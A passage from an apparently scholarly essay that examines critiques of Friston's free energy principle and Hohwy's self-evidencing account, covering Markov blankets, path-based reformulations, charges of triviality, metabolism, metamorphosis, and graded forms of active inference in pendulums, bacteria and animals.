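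The reason is that influences take time. A rat's brain may keep traces of the lamp's warmth after the receptors have returned to normal. Someone who knew the present state of the receptors and muscles could still learn something about the brain by seeing that the lamp was on.

The free energy lemma, the step in which Friston rewrites the motion of internal and active states as a descent on free energy, has a further problem. It requires a belief about external states that depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues found systems for which no suitable belief exists, and others for which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian posterior. They concluded that Friston had given no good reason to think that internal states appear to solve the problem of inference. They did not reject the general idea, and noted that their critique does not apply to models that simply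 assume an agent that minimizes free energy.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues accepted that the two descriptions of the blanket are independent. They limited the principle to systems that satisfy both, and admitted that the early papers had not made this explicit. On the second problem, they argued that the size of the gap between free energy and surprisal doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere. Free energy and surprisal would then have the same slopes, so a system would move in the same way on either. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They also tied the beliefs to average internal states rather than actual ones, so that the system performs inference only on average.

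This reply preserves the mathematics but weakens Hohwy's position. If a rat's free energy were always five nats above its surprisal, the rat would move just as the principle describes, even though its beliefs could be badly wrong. Biehl and colleagues also doubt that the revised version is about the brain. The average internal state, given the state of the blanket, can be worked out from the blanket alone, so it can't carry more information about the outside world than the receptors and muscles do. It is also unclear in what sense the actual internal states encode the belief.

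Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems satisfy the conditions. They studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that could satisfy them, because they could solve these by hand. They found that the conditions hold only for a narrow range of systems, in which the influences between agent and environment are symmetrical. Living things lack this symmetry because they regulate what passes in and out. Biehl and colleagues had found something similar in one later version of the conditions, which implies that the senses can't directly influence the internal states.

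Aguilera and colleagues also questioned whether free energy describes what such systems do. At best, the free energy gradient gives the average change that follows when a rat's receptors are in a certain state. What the rat does at any one of those moments also depends on how it got there, which the average leaves out. In a two-variable model, the average change pointed away from the resting point to which the system returned. For weak coupling, they found the description accurate only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Such an agent couldn't gather evidence by acting. They compared the free energy principle to the claim that organisms maximize fitness on average, which may be true of a population but reveal little about what one animal will do next.

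Several replies appeared in 2022. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* argues that whether blankets arise depends on the form of the solenoidal flow, and that spatially extended systems whose parts interact only with their neighbors may generally have them. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* denies that the absence of solenoidal coupling is a strict test of whether something counts as a system. Ramstead and colleagues, who include one of the critics, Beren Millidge, describe the linear systems as edge cases. In their view, the principle applies to these systems but reveals nothing interesting about them, because the most likely external state doesn't change and so there is nothing to track. They cite a proof that, for a broad class of systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which makes it large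 in this sense.

The result about size is a good answer to the charge that blankets are rare, though Ramstead and colleagues grant that the blanket is only approximate in some of the more interesting cases. The result doesn't show that the averages describe an individual animal. Aguilera and colleagues expected stronger and nonlinear coupling to make both problems worse, but left this for later work. Neither side has calculated whether anything as complicated as a rat meets the conditions.

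### Paths instead of states

Friston's main response to worries about the steady state has been to do without it. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assigns probabilities to whole sequences of states, called paths. A growing rat never returns to last month's weight, so its weight has no steady distribution, but its growth can still follow a typical path. The surprisal of a path depends on how far random disturbances push it away from f(x). The most likely path is the one with no disturbances, and large objects follow it closely because the disturbances in their many parts average out.

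The generative model also changes. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), it is now a joint distribution over the paths of external and sensory states. Ramstead and colleagues call this version the simplest and most general, and point out that Friston originally framed the principle in terms of paths. The path-based version also lets them answer the criticism that the principle can't handle systems whose behavior depends on their history.

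In the path-based version, the free energy lemma has a very short proof. Friston and colleagues define the belief that goes with the most likely internal path as the Bayesian posterior given the blanket path. This makes the KL divergence zero, so free energy equals surprisal. The definition works if different blanket paths always go with different internal paths. Biehl and colleagues had already observed that setting the belief equal to the posterior would make the lemma "trivially true". The proof is correct, but it leaves open whether anything in a brain fits the definition. Friston and colleagues say one can claim only that a system "looks as if" it is inferring, because an observer can measure the blanket but not what is behind it.

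The new version still assumes that f(x) stays the same during the period in question, which must be fairly short. It also weakens the connection with survival. Suppose the lamp in the rat's cage fails on a very cold night and the rat is too weak to shiver. Its most likely path is then to cool down and die. Under the probabilities that actually govern the rat, dying would have low surprisal and recovery high surprisal. The older version ruled this out by assuming a steady state, because a system that keeps returning to the same states doesn't die. Friston and colleagues say that the probabilities of sensory paths capture what is characteristic of a system. If "characteristic" means typical of a living rat, the new version again assumes that the rat survives.

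### Correcting errors without a teacher

In 2021, Hohwy argued that self-supervision gives us a philosophical reason to accept the principle. If an animal reacts to a sheep in the dark as it reacts to dogs, a teacher could say that it made a mistake. Without a teacher, it is hard to say why the animal is wrong about dogs rather than correctly applying a broader category of "dog or sheep". Appealing to labeled examples doesn't help, since someone has to supply the labels and the animal has to grasp what they mean.

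Hohwy's solution is that the animal can use free energy as a standard for judging its own beliefs. In the worked example, the rat that keeps its prior belief has a free energy 0.70 nats higher than necessary, and it could discover this by trying other beliefs. Lowering free energy also brings the belief closer to the Bayesian posterior, so Hohwy regards it as a standard of rationality. A category like "dog or sheep" would be a mistake if it led to more prediction error than the alternatives, though he allows that the principle might permit it otherwise.

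Machine-learning engineers usually reserve the term "self-supervision" for systems that learn by predicting parts of the data withheld from them, whereas Hohwy means any system that gets its standards from its own model and exploration. He thinks the principle is valuable because any process theory that conforms to it will describe a system that needs no teacher. This gives people a reason to believe the principle only if they agree that self-supervision is a basic thing to explain.

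The technical dispute is a problem for this argument, because a system can correct errors only if it can make them. The rat in the worked example can be wrong because its belief and the posterior are separate numbers. In the path-based proof they are equal by definition, so the belief corresponding to the most likely path is never wrong in this sense. Hohwy could reply that the errors are a real brain's departures from its most likely path. But then every random fluctuation would be an error, and correction would just be the fluctuation dying away. Friston's earlier version allows a gap between belief and posterior, but it doesn't require the gap to shrink.

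Hohwy's argument works best for systems that have a belief and a model as separate physical quantities and adjust one to fit the other. A brain may well be such a system, but this doesn't follow from its persistence.

Free energy also doesn't determine which expectations the rat should correct. Suppose the rat's cage is so cold that the rat is warm only half the time. Its readings will then have an average surprisal of about 1.03 nats. It could reduce this to 0.69 by learning to expect warmth only half the time, but it would then no longer treat cold as something to escape. Hohwy holds that the states an organism expects to occupy define what kind of system it is, which would explain why a rat can't stop expecting to be mostly warm and remain a rat. But the rat inherited this expectation from ancestors that kept warm, rather than arriving at it by checking its free energy. Animals with less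 suitable expectations died out, so natural selection provided some of the correction that a learner can otherwise get from labeled examples.

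## Whether the claim is trivially true

In Friston's derivation, the states that a system expects are defined as the states it is usually in. Critics object that this makes the claim trivial, because no observation could count against it. Under this definition, everything that lasts is mostly in the states it expects, and so maximizes the evidence for itself.

The healthy rat's temperature is normal 90% of the time, slightly off 9% of the time and far off 1% of the time. Under a model with those probabilities, its average surprisal is 0.36 nats. A sick rat might survive with figures of 30%, 40% and 30%. Its average surprisal is 2.38 nats under the healthy rat's model, which fits it badly, and 1.09 nats under a model built from its own record. No other probabilities would give the sick rat a lower average, because average surprisal is always lowest when a model's probabilities equal the recorded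 frequencies. A model built from a thing's own record therefore fits that thing as well as possible, whatever the thing does.

The claim can fail only if something other than the record determines which states the rat expects. A biologist might take them from healthy rats, or from the activity of the rat's brain. A rat with an infection may shiver at 37 °C because its body is now defending a higher temperature, which is what happens in a fever. Going by its record, 39 °C is improbable, so the rat is working towards a surprising state. A defender can reply that the rat's model makes 39 °C probable during an infection. That may well be right, but someone who adds such a condition whenever a rat does something unexpected will never find a rat that fails to self-evidence.

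### Redescribing survival or explaining it

The philosopher Daniel Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that defenders of the free energy principle conflate a description with an explanation. The description is that any self-organizing system that persists can be treated as if it were minimizing free energy. The explanation is that such systems persist because their mechanisms actually minimize free energy, using a probability model and approximate Bayesian inference. Williams thinks the description plausibly applies to everything that persists but implies nothing about how brains work. The explanation would have implications for brains, but it is false of many systems.

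His main example is the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. The engine spins two weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which slows it down. Engineers can build a governor from scratch, so they know what every part does, and none of the parts performs Bayesian inference. Someone can still write equations in which the governor "predicts" the engine's speed and acts to make the prediction come true. The arms and the valve would move the same way if nobody had written those equations.

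One step in Friston's argument does sound like an explanation. A system can't calculate its surprisal, so it must minimize free energy instead. Friston and his colleagues have called minimizing surprise a "tautological truism", and have said that the free energy principle explains how systems do it. Williams replies that calculating surprisal is a problem for the scientist who chose to describe the system in terms of probabilities, not for the system. A Watt governor doesn't have to calculate surprisal, so it doesn't need a substitute for it.

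Williams points out that Friston and his colleagues acknowledged the distinction in a 2006 paper. They noted that earlier work had used free energy to explain particular mechanisms, and proposed to go "a step further" by suggesting that its minimization is mandatory in biological systems. Williams considers this a different kind of claim, because research could show that the cortex lacks a particular mechanism but could never show that a persisting system can't be redescribed as minimizing free energy.

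An anonymous reviewer objected that scientists sometimes explain things by mathematics alone, without describing mechanisms. The reviewer's example was Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If males were rare, the average male would have more offspring than the average female, so parents who tended to have sons would have more grandchildren, and males would become more common. This explains the ratio without any details about chromosomes. Williams answers that the explanation still depends on a fact about the world, that natural selection acts on how parents reproduce. Without that, the ratio could be different. The argument for the free energy principle starts only from the fact that something persists, so it doesn't depend on a fact like this that could have been otherwise.

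Hohwy has said that he wants to analyze existence in terms of minimizing surprise, which is the descriptive reading, and not to explain one by the other. But his 2026 definition does offer an explanation, since it requires that a model exists *because* it is used to explain observations. The a priori argument supports the analysis but not this explanation.

### Bacteria, thermostats and brains

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" and says that its defenders widely agree. He objects to it as a theory of the whole brain, including, for example, the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He accepts the idea that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, which an experiment could have shown to be false.

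Byrnes, a physicist by training, doesn't think this settles the matter, because every proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense. Some are still worth knowing, such as Noether's theorem, which connects each symmetry in the laws of physics with a quantity that stays constant. A physicist who tries to prove without it that an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum will more or less prove the theorem along the way. Byrnes puts the free energy principle among the theorems that nobody needs, because every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it.

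He supports this with a quiz about a thermostat connected to a heater. What happens if the thermostat's spring is a bit sticky? What if two thermostats control the heater, and it turns on only when both call for heat? What if it can turn on only once an hour? People who think of the thermostat as a feedback device can answer easily. With a sticky spring, for instance, the temperature swings over a wider range. People who think of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature, and acting to fulfil the prediction, would find the questions much harder. Byrnes hasn't given anyone this quiz, but his guess about how people would do is plausible.

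Byrnes also argues that a principle covering both bacteria and people is a poor place to start on questions about curiosity or creativity. This argument is weaker, since the chemistry of cells also covers both and neuroscientists need it. His argument about what follows from the principle is better. A simple organism that evolved in uniform, unchanging surroundings would have no use for learning about its environment, and might have no means of doing so. But it exists, so the free energy principle applies to it. Anyone who says that agents learn a model of their environment *in order to* minimize free energy must therefore be adding a further assumption, which may be true of rats and false of this organism.

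The same vocabulary can hide differences within a single brain. A rat that wrongly expected its cage to be warm learns from its next sensation what it should have expected, but a rat that presses a useless button does not learn which button it should have pressed. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms to correct its predictions and to choose its actions. One equation can cover both, but he thinks using it takes researchers further from understanding how either works.

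### Metabolism

Williams and Byrnes think the principle is true but empty. Nave thinks it is wrong about organisms, because it treats survival as keeping a fixed statistical profile. Penguin Random House's summary of her book *A Drive to Survive* describes the view she criticizes as the idea that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity.

In her thesis, Nave compares a bacterium with the control center of Britain's electricity grid. The control center keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts by monitoring millions of sensors and calling on reserves when demand rises. It also depends on the grid, because its computers run on electricity. But if the power fails for a week, the wires and transistors will remain, and the center can start up again. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are always breaking down, and it has to rebuild them with energy and materials that they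 help it obtain. Without a supply of energy, its structure falls apart for good.

Someone who recorded only how steady each system was could miss this difference. The grid's voltage and the bacterium's chemistry might have equally narrow distributions, though only the bacterium is rebuilding itself. According to New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive*, Nave objects that this whole tradition treats organisms as merely complex.

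Nave adds that metabolism depends on what a system is made of. Anything that follows the right steps is adding, whether it uses electricity or water in tubes, but metabolism has to take in real energy and material. A simulation can't do that, however detailed it is, just as a wall in a computer game can't hold up a roof. A probability distribution is purely formal, so a living cell and a perfect simulation of it could share the same distribution.

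None of this shows the statistical description is false. A bacterium can replace all its molecules while the concentration of each enzyme stays the same, just as a fountain keeps its shape while water moves through it. Nave accepts that scientists can sometimes ignore this turnover of material and treat an organism like a machine. So if self-evidencing only means staying within a narrow range of states, metabolism doesn't count against it. But metabolism does show that an organism maintains more than its range of states.

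### Growth, metamorphosis and new abilities

Organisms also change in ways that alter their statistics. An embryo passes through a series of forms and never returns to them. Nave considers a charitable reading on which an organism grows toward a steady state and then keeps it as an adult. This reading works well enough for a rat, which grows for a few months and then stays much the same.

A caterpillar is a harder case, because the surprisal of having wings depends on the group to which the observer compares the animal. A model built from the record of one caterpillar's life so far gives having wings a probability of zero, and so an infinite surprisal. A model built from the whole lives of many butterflies gives it a surprisal of only about 1.4 nats for the same caterpillar, if they spend a quarter of their lives with wings.

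Defenders of the principle sometimes concede that the butterfly is an odd exception, but Nave replies that such changes aren't especially odd. About 500 species of fish can change sex. Short-horned grasshoppers turn into swarming locusts, with different bodies and behavior, when enough of them crowd together. The bacterium *E. coli*, which normally lives on glucose, starts making the enzymes to digest lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. People make similar changes in their behavior. In one study, researchers could predict the locations of mobile phone users with 93% accuracy over three months, but someone with a very regular life may abandon it for a cabin in Siberia. Nave says that such a move should count as death if survival meant keeping the same pattern.

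Some of Friston's collaborators respond by applying the principle at several scales. One bacterium's switch to lactose is surprising given its own past, but at any time a constant share of the species may be making the switch, so the switch has a stable probability for the species. Nave objects that the right scale can't just be "whatever scale at which it happens to be true". She also doubts that much can be inferred about one animal from the statistics of its species. An individual might need far longer than its lifetime to visit all the states its species visits. For humans, the range of states is so wide that knowing it would hardly help predict what a particular person will do.

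Here the principle is either false or uninformative. If the expected states are those of one animal over a fairly short period, the caterpillar is a counterexample. If an observer may choose a longer period or a larger group after seeing what the animal does, there are no counterexamples, but the principle doesn't rule out any behavior.

Friston's newer version, which assigns probabilities to paths instead of states, is a good answer to the cases of growth and metamorphosis, at least where a species has a typical path. Biologists know the typical path of a butterfly's life from other butterflies, so before they look at a particular caterpillar, they can predict that it will form a pupa, and they might be wrong.

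Nave has a harder case, in which the set of possible states changes. Bacteria sometimes pick up genes from one another, and *E. coli* may have acquired one of its genes for digesting lactose this way. Before that, no bacterium of its kind had any probability of digesting lactose, over any period. Human inventions have the same effect more quickly. When Nave's great-grandmother was born, nobody could have been several miles above the Atlantic, but by 1990 people were often there. Nave draws on the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and his colleagues, who hold that nobody can list an organism's possible states in advance, so no fixed set of equations can describe its life. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) develop an alternative along these lines, in which a living system's disorganization allows it to reorganize in new ways.

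A list of every possible arrangement of molecules wouldn't show which arrangements count as the same bacterium staying alive, which is what the expected states were meant to specify. A physicist might object that the list would include a bacterium that digests lactose, but that doesn't solve this problem. Nave's argument is therefore strongest against self-evidencing as a definition of an organism. It matters less to someone who only needs a model of a rat to work for a short time.

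### What Hohwy and Nave make of each other

In an endnote, Hohwy calls *A Drive to Survive* a "comprehensive and detailed counterpart" to his own book, with "a more embodied or enactivist approach to the free energy principle". This generous description understates their disagreement. Nave's thesis concludes that the principle fails as a theory of life, whereas a different approach to the principle would presumably keep it.

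Nave's book came out a year before Hohwy's, and her main target is Friston. In the thesis, though, she mentions Hohwy's evidentiary boundary as an example of how writers on free energy have used the Markov blanket for much more demanding purposes than its inventor intended. She thinks the concept doesn't capture what an organism needs to exist.

Hohwy's introduction doesn't reply directly to the argument from change, but it has the beginnings of a reply. Hohwy describes humans as "agents of volatility", who live in and exploit surroundings that can change abruptly, and he thinks people can reshape their preferences and even their selves. An agent like this might expect to move house or change career now and then, so these changes wouldn't count against its model. This deals with the example of the cabin in Siberia. It is less clear how Hohwy would deal with the airplane, because expecting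 *something* to change doesn't give any particular probability to an outcome that nobody has yet imagined.

### An analysis of existence, or a principle like least action

Hohwy's main reply to the charge of triviality is that he is analyzing what it is for a self-organizing thing to exist, so it is not a flaw that experiments can't refute his claim.

Philosophers value analyses that are true by definition, but an analysis can be wrong. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs but didn't seem to have knowledge. Something that plainly exists but doesn't keep to its expected states would likewise be a counterexample to Hohwy's analysis, and the caterpillar looks like one. Hohwy could deny that the caterpillar and the butterfly are the same thing, or count both forms as expected. He could also say that the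 analysis doesn't apply to the caterpillar under this description, since he allows that the principle "may or may not apply" to a system depending on how someone describes it. But he intends self-evidencing to describe any self-organizing thing that exists, so excluding the hard cases would mean giving up that aim.

Hohwy's comparison with the principle of least action is more promising. For a ball of mass m moving vertically at speed v and height h, the action is

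S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

where g is the strength of gravity. The principle is that the ball follows a path on which small changes make no difference to S, to a first approximation. From this, a physicist can work out that the ball accelerates downwards at g. If a real ball did anything else, the physicist would look for a missing force, such as air resistance, and could check by repeating the experiment in a vacuum. So although nobody tests the principle on its own, it has testable consequences once a physicist has specified the energies, and the physicist doesn't obtain these from the path that the principle is used to predict.

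In Friston's principle, the generative model takes the place of the energies. If a biologist takes a rat's model from other rats, or from recordings of its brain, the comparison is good, because the rat might then behave differently from the prediction. If the biologist takes the model from the same behavior it is meant to explain, the rat can't deviate from it. Hohwy has said that he doesn't intend complete parity between the principles. He has also pointed out that a projectile conforms to the physical principle without computing anything, which suggests that a rat's brain could conform to Friston's principle without performing inference.

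One of Byrnes's readers similarly objected that his complaints would apply equally to Hamiltonian mechanics, which is also general enough to cover both atoms and stars. Byrnes replied that people who refuse to learn Hamiltonian mechanics keep running into it when they try to solve practical problems. He added that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", since that is a particular fact about stars. He thinks writers on free energy make this mistake when they derive particular facts about brains from a principle that covers everything.

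### Testing process theories instead

Hohwy once thought evidence could count against the free energy principle. He compared the principle to the theory of evolution. If biologists found that evolution couldn't explain why most spiders have eight eyes, he argued, people would begin to doubt evolution everywhere. The free energy principle was likewise either true everywhere or false. He thought evidence would be important in deciding whether areas below the cortex work without prediction errors. On his current view, finding that they do would refute a process theory but wouldn't count against self-evidencing.

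Process theories can fail. Predictive coding, for example, usually assumes that the brain represents its uncertainty as a bell curve, which has a single peak. When people look at a figure that can be seen in two ways, they tend to see one version and then the other. Friston took this as a sign that the brain does not represent two peaks at once. If people regularly saw both versions together, that would be evidence against the assumption but not against the free energy principle, because a different process theory could use a distribution with two peaks.

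*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) points to DishBrain, an experiment that connected human or rodent neurons in a dish to a simulated version of Pong, applying ideas from active inference. Within five minutes of play, the neurons showed apparent learning that the controls did not. DishBrain shows that the framework can suggest experiments. But if the neurons hadn't learned, they would still have existed in their dish, and on Friston's account would still have been minimizing free energy. So the experiment tested the added ideas about how neurons respond to feedback.

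Williams accepts that people have used the framework to produce many process theories, some of which may turn out to be true, but he denies that the general principle is a reason to prefer them. An accurate theory of the brain that never mentions free energy would still describe a system that persists, and that system would also behave as if it were minimizing free energy. One reviewer granted this but said that process theories are meant to describe systems that minimize free energy explicitly. Williams takes this reply as a concession, because the reason to look for such systems must then come from experiments.

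Hohwy replies that the principle can still regulate process theories, by ensuring that they describe systems that learn without a teacher. He has suggested that a perceptron, a simple network that learns from labeled examples, doesn't conform to the principle. The principle would then have content, because it would exclude something. But a computer running a perceptron can last for years, and in Friston's most general version every lasting thing conforms. Hohwy must mean something more by "conform" than Friston does. If he means that a system corrects its own beliefs using its own model, the claim isn't trivial, because some lasting things fail the test, but he can no longer derive it from the fact that something exists.

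Hohwy acknowledges that self-evidencing "wants to have its cake and eat it too" by being both exclusive and inclusive. He hopes to resolve this tension by unifying theories of attention, decision and the self. They could all conform to self-evidencing without losing their own insights, and researchers could then see that they fit together. This would be valuable even if the principle predicted nothing new, but only if translating the theories into its terms revealed connections that researchers had missed. A vocabulary that fits every accurate theory doesn't by itself show that any two of them are related.

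### The uses of "as if"

A more modest defense is that the claim is not meant literally. Van Es (2020) argues in *Living models or life modelled?* that the models in the free energy principle are scientists' tools, and that researchers should not confuse them with models an organism might use to get around. Ramstead and colleagues describe systems that "look as if" they are estimating the causes of their sensory states, and offer the mathematics as a language for describing the forces and constraints that govern those systems.

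"As if" descriptions are common in science and often useful. Williams mentions biologists who describe animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, and economists who describe people as if they were maximizing expected utility. Both descriptions can turn out to be wrong. Biologists can count an animal's offspring separately from watching how it behaves, and may find that a habit reduces the number. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, much as a rat's expectations are read from its record, but some choices would still violate their theory. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea doesn't fit any ranking. If a rat's probabilities are just the frequencies of its states, it has no comparable way to violate them.

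Friston argues that an "as if" description needn't be approximate. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity and describe its movement exactly at that scale, although someone planning a landing would have to know about the craters. Friston thinks that, at a suitable scale, inference exactly describes the activity of large groups of neurons. But the astronomer can show that the scale is suitable by predicting where the moon will be next year. To do the same for a rat, a researcher could fit a generative model to the rat's first month in the cage, then predict what it does in the second month, when the lamp has moved. The model might predict this better or worse than a description of the rat as a feedback device.

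Success would show that the model was useful for that rat, but not that the rat *is* the model. A model can usefully treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although the moon is more than that. Van Es can accept this because he regards the model as the scientist's tool, but Hohwy needs it to be literally true that the rat is the model.

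## Pendulums, cells and animals: degrees of self-evidencing

On Friston's account, anything with a Markov blanket gathers evidence for its own existence, so if a rat is a model of its world, a pendulum may be one too. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) raised this problem in *The Markov blankets of life*, though they shared Friston's view and wanted to use Markov blankets to explain how living things keep themselves going. They worried that such a broad claim might explain nothing about life in particular.

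Their example goes back to the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens, who noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, which affects the other pendulum. If someone holds the beam still, the pendulums stop influencing each other. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore treat the beam as a Markov blanket. They also treat each pendulum as a generative model of the other, because anyone who knows how one is swinging can infer how the other is.

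Kirchhoff and colleagues support this with mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. Suppose each pendulum is on the left half the time. If they swing independently, their mutual information is zero. If they are on opposite sides 95% of the time, it is about 0.49 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the pendulums are "effectively obliged to actively infer each other". But mutual information shows only that two things are correlated. The halves of a torn banknote match perfectly, but neither infers anything about the other. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which pendulum is the agent and which is the environment.

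The beam may not even be a Markov blanket. Both pendulums push it, so someone who knows exactly how the beam moved and how hard one pendulum pushed can work out how hard the other pushed. But the worry doesn't depend on this example. Friston counts a drop of oil as self-evidencing, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that flames and traveling waves can have Markov blankets.

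### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues call what the pendulums do "mere active inference", in contrast to "adaptive active inference", in which a system can change how its environment affects it. A pendulum has to respond to whatever its beam is doing. If it could jump from beam to beam, it could look for beams whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums. But it would then need a model that included pendulums it hadn't yet encountered.

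Their more realistic example is an animal that can't swim, standing on a riverbank. It can't observe what happens when it falls in without falling in, so they argue that it needs a model of where each possible action would lead. They say such a model has temporal or counterfactual depth. The animal uses it to choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines how far the likely outcomes are from the ones it prefers with how uncertain it expects to be.

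The example doesn't quite support the argument. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' story, the first animal to reach the river goes in to find out what it is like, and drowns. After some generations of natural selection, its relatives expect not to be in water and keep a safe distance. But an animal could inherit a tendency to back away from water without any model of what would happen if it fell in. Kirchhoff and colleagues assume that an animal that can regulate its contact with the environment can also foresee the results of its actions, but these are separate abilities.

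They also argue that the pendulums lack autonomy because their past affects their future only through their present state. In Friston's basic equation, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, the same is true of a rat and its surroundings, as long as the random disturbances ω are independent from one moment to the next. The rat differs from the pendulums in that its present state includes traces of past meals and expectations about the next one.

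### What each step adds

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) separate these abilities by describing three imaginary creatures, each with a more elaborate model than the last. Along with the pendulum and the thermostat, the creatures form a rough scale.

Unlike a pendulum, a thermostat has a target and a way of correcting departures from it. It turns on the heater when the room falls below 20 °C, for example. But the thermostat's survival doesn't depend on the temperature it regulates, and it will last about as long in a cold room as in a warm one.

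A bacterium regulates something it needs. Corcoran and colleagues' simplest creature is loosely based on *E. coli*, and its model contains a fixed expectation that nutrient molecules will occupy its receptors. It keeps swimming straight ahead if its prediction error has fallen since the last sample, and tumbles into a random new direction if the error has risen. It therefore tends to move towards food without a map. Corcoran and colleagues compare it with a creature that changes only its internal states. When food becomes scarce, that creature keeps slowing its metabolism until it starves.

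The simple swimmer reacts only to the latest change, so a chance dip in the number of molecules can make it tumble out of a rich patch. Corcoran and colleagues' next creature has a molecular clock. Suppose the liquid it lives in gets colder and thicker every night, so that swimming takes more energy. At first the creature may take the extra effort as a sign that it is in a bad place, and tumble more. Its clock lets it learn that swimming gets harder at the same time each day, and save the chemistry that uses the most energy for the warmer hours.

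Physiologists call this kind of anticipation allostasis. Homeostasis, in the narrow sense, corrects a deviation after it has occurred. A mammal that notices a predator speeds up its heart and releases energy before anything is wrong with its body. These changes move the animal out of its usual states, which temporarily increases prediction error, but they make it less likely to be eaten. Anticipation can go wrong. The creature with the clock will start its day on schedule even on an unusually cold morning, and travelers who cross several time zones have a similar problem.

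A creature can prepare for the night without comparing possible actions, but Corcoran and colleagues' third creature can compare them. They imagine a bacterium for which tumbling is riskier in sunny surroundings, because sunlight dries up the patches of food. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying put gives it a 40% chance of finding enough food, while tumbling gives it a 60% chance in a shady world and a 10% chance in a sunny one. If the two worlds are equally likely, tumbling gives it a 35% chance, so it should stay put. If it detects little light and concludes that the chance of a sunny world is only 10%, tumbling gives it a 55% chance, so it should tumble. It can also act just to find out which world it is in.

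People use the same ability over much longer periods. A hungry person can order a meal at once, or go shopping and cook, which leaves her hungry for longer but may be cheaper and healthier. To compare these options, she has to predict how she will feel and what she is likely to do, so her model has to include herself. Hohwy adds that some animals may also represent the beliefs they would have after acting. The hungry person, for example, may realize that if she looks in the fridge, she will know whether she needs to go shopping.

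These steps don't correspond neatly to groups of organisms. Real *E. coli* combine several kinds of chemical information and show signs of a daily rhythm, so they may be more like the creature with the clock than the simple swimmer. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that all living things may anticipate to some extent, and they mention evidence that rodents, members of the crow family and primates consider alternatives. They also warn that a more elaborate model doesn't necessarily make an organism better adapted, because a simple organism may be just as good at staying within its usual range of states.

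### Kind or degree

Corcoran and colleagues draw a line between anticipating the future and comparing possible actions, and count only creatures that can compare possible actions as cognitive. They think the differences among those creatures are a matter of degree. Kirchhoff and colleagues draw their line lower, because they hold that every biological system must have a model with temporal depth. The simple swimmer is a counterexample, at least in principle, because it changes its relation to its environment by moving but has no model of the future.

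It would be hard to tell from behavior alone which side of Corcoran and colleagues' line a creature was on. Natural selection could produce a bacterium that tumbles readily in the shade and rarely in the sun, and it would behave much like one that compared possible worlds. Corcoran and colleagues recommend the simpler explanation wherever it works. They would change their minds about *E. coli* if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan where to swim. They also accept that there may be no sharp line, only a gradual transition from simpler kinds of regulation to cognition.

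If the claim is about mechanisms, the difference can be one of kind, because a creature either has something inside it that represents the results of actions it hasn't taken and affects what it does, or it doesn't. If the claim is only that a creature behaves *as if* it compared its options, the boundary is much less clear, since the bacterium with an inherited rule behaves that way too.

An animal higher on the scale can cope with a wider range of circumstances, but it doesn't necessarily gather more evidence for itself, and it may well be surprised more often. A good clock is more predictable than any animal. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this, and even say that the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference is to become like one of Huygens' pendulums, in a world with no uncertainty about what to do. Their example is the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has found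 a permanent place to live, though Corcoran and colleagues point out that this is an exaggeration.

The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference comes mainly from biology. Kirchhoff and colleagues take the idea of adaptivity from the enactivist philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo. On his account, an organism can distinguish between situations that are equally survivable now but have different implications for its future. Kirchhoff and colleagues add the premise that living things regulate themselves in changing surroundings, and infer that living things need models of the future. Having a Markov blanket doesn't imply any of this. At one point they say that any system with a Markov blanket will embody processes of self-production, but this can't be right if their pendulums have one, because a clockmaker produced the pendulums.

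*A Matter of Time* (2026), which presents a general theory of agency, starts from biology instead. It bases agency on organizational closure, in which the parts of a living thing produce and maintain one another. On this view, Markov blankets and active inference only redescribe what this organization does, and having a Markov blanket doesn't make something alive or an agent. This avoids the pendulum problem, but it means self-evidencing no longer explains agency.

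Hohwy's universal claim is compatible with the scale, because he holds that all self-organizing systems self-evidence, but in different ways. He could also deny that a pendulum organizes itself. He would then need to define self-organization without appealing to self-evidencing, and Di Paolo's biology is an obvious source for such a definition. In either case, the scale doesn't follow from the universal claim, because the argument from existence applies equally to a bacterium and a person. The differences between them have to come from facts about their bodies, brains and surroundings.

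### Strange things

Friston and his collaborators have since tried to distinguish agents from other things mathematically. In their paper on paths, they use "particle" for anything, of any size, that has internal states and a Markov blanket. An inert particle has no active states, so its internal states can't affect anything outside it, and nobody could ever observe whether they were inferring anything. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They therefore limit claims about minds to active particles, which they say stops the principle from implying that everything has a mind.

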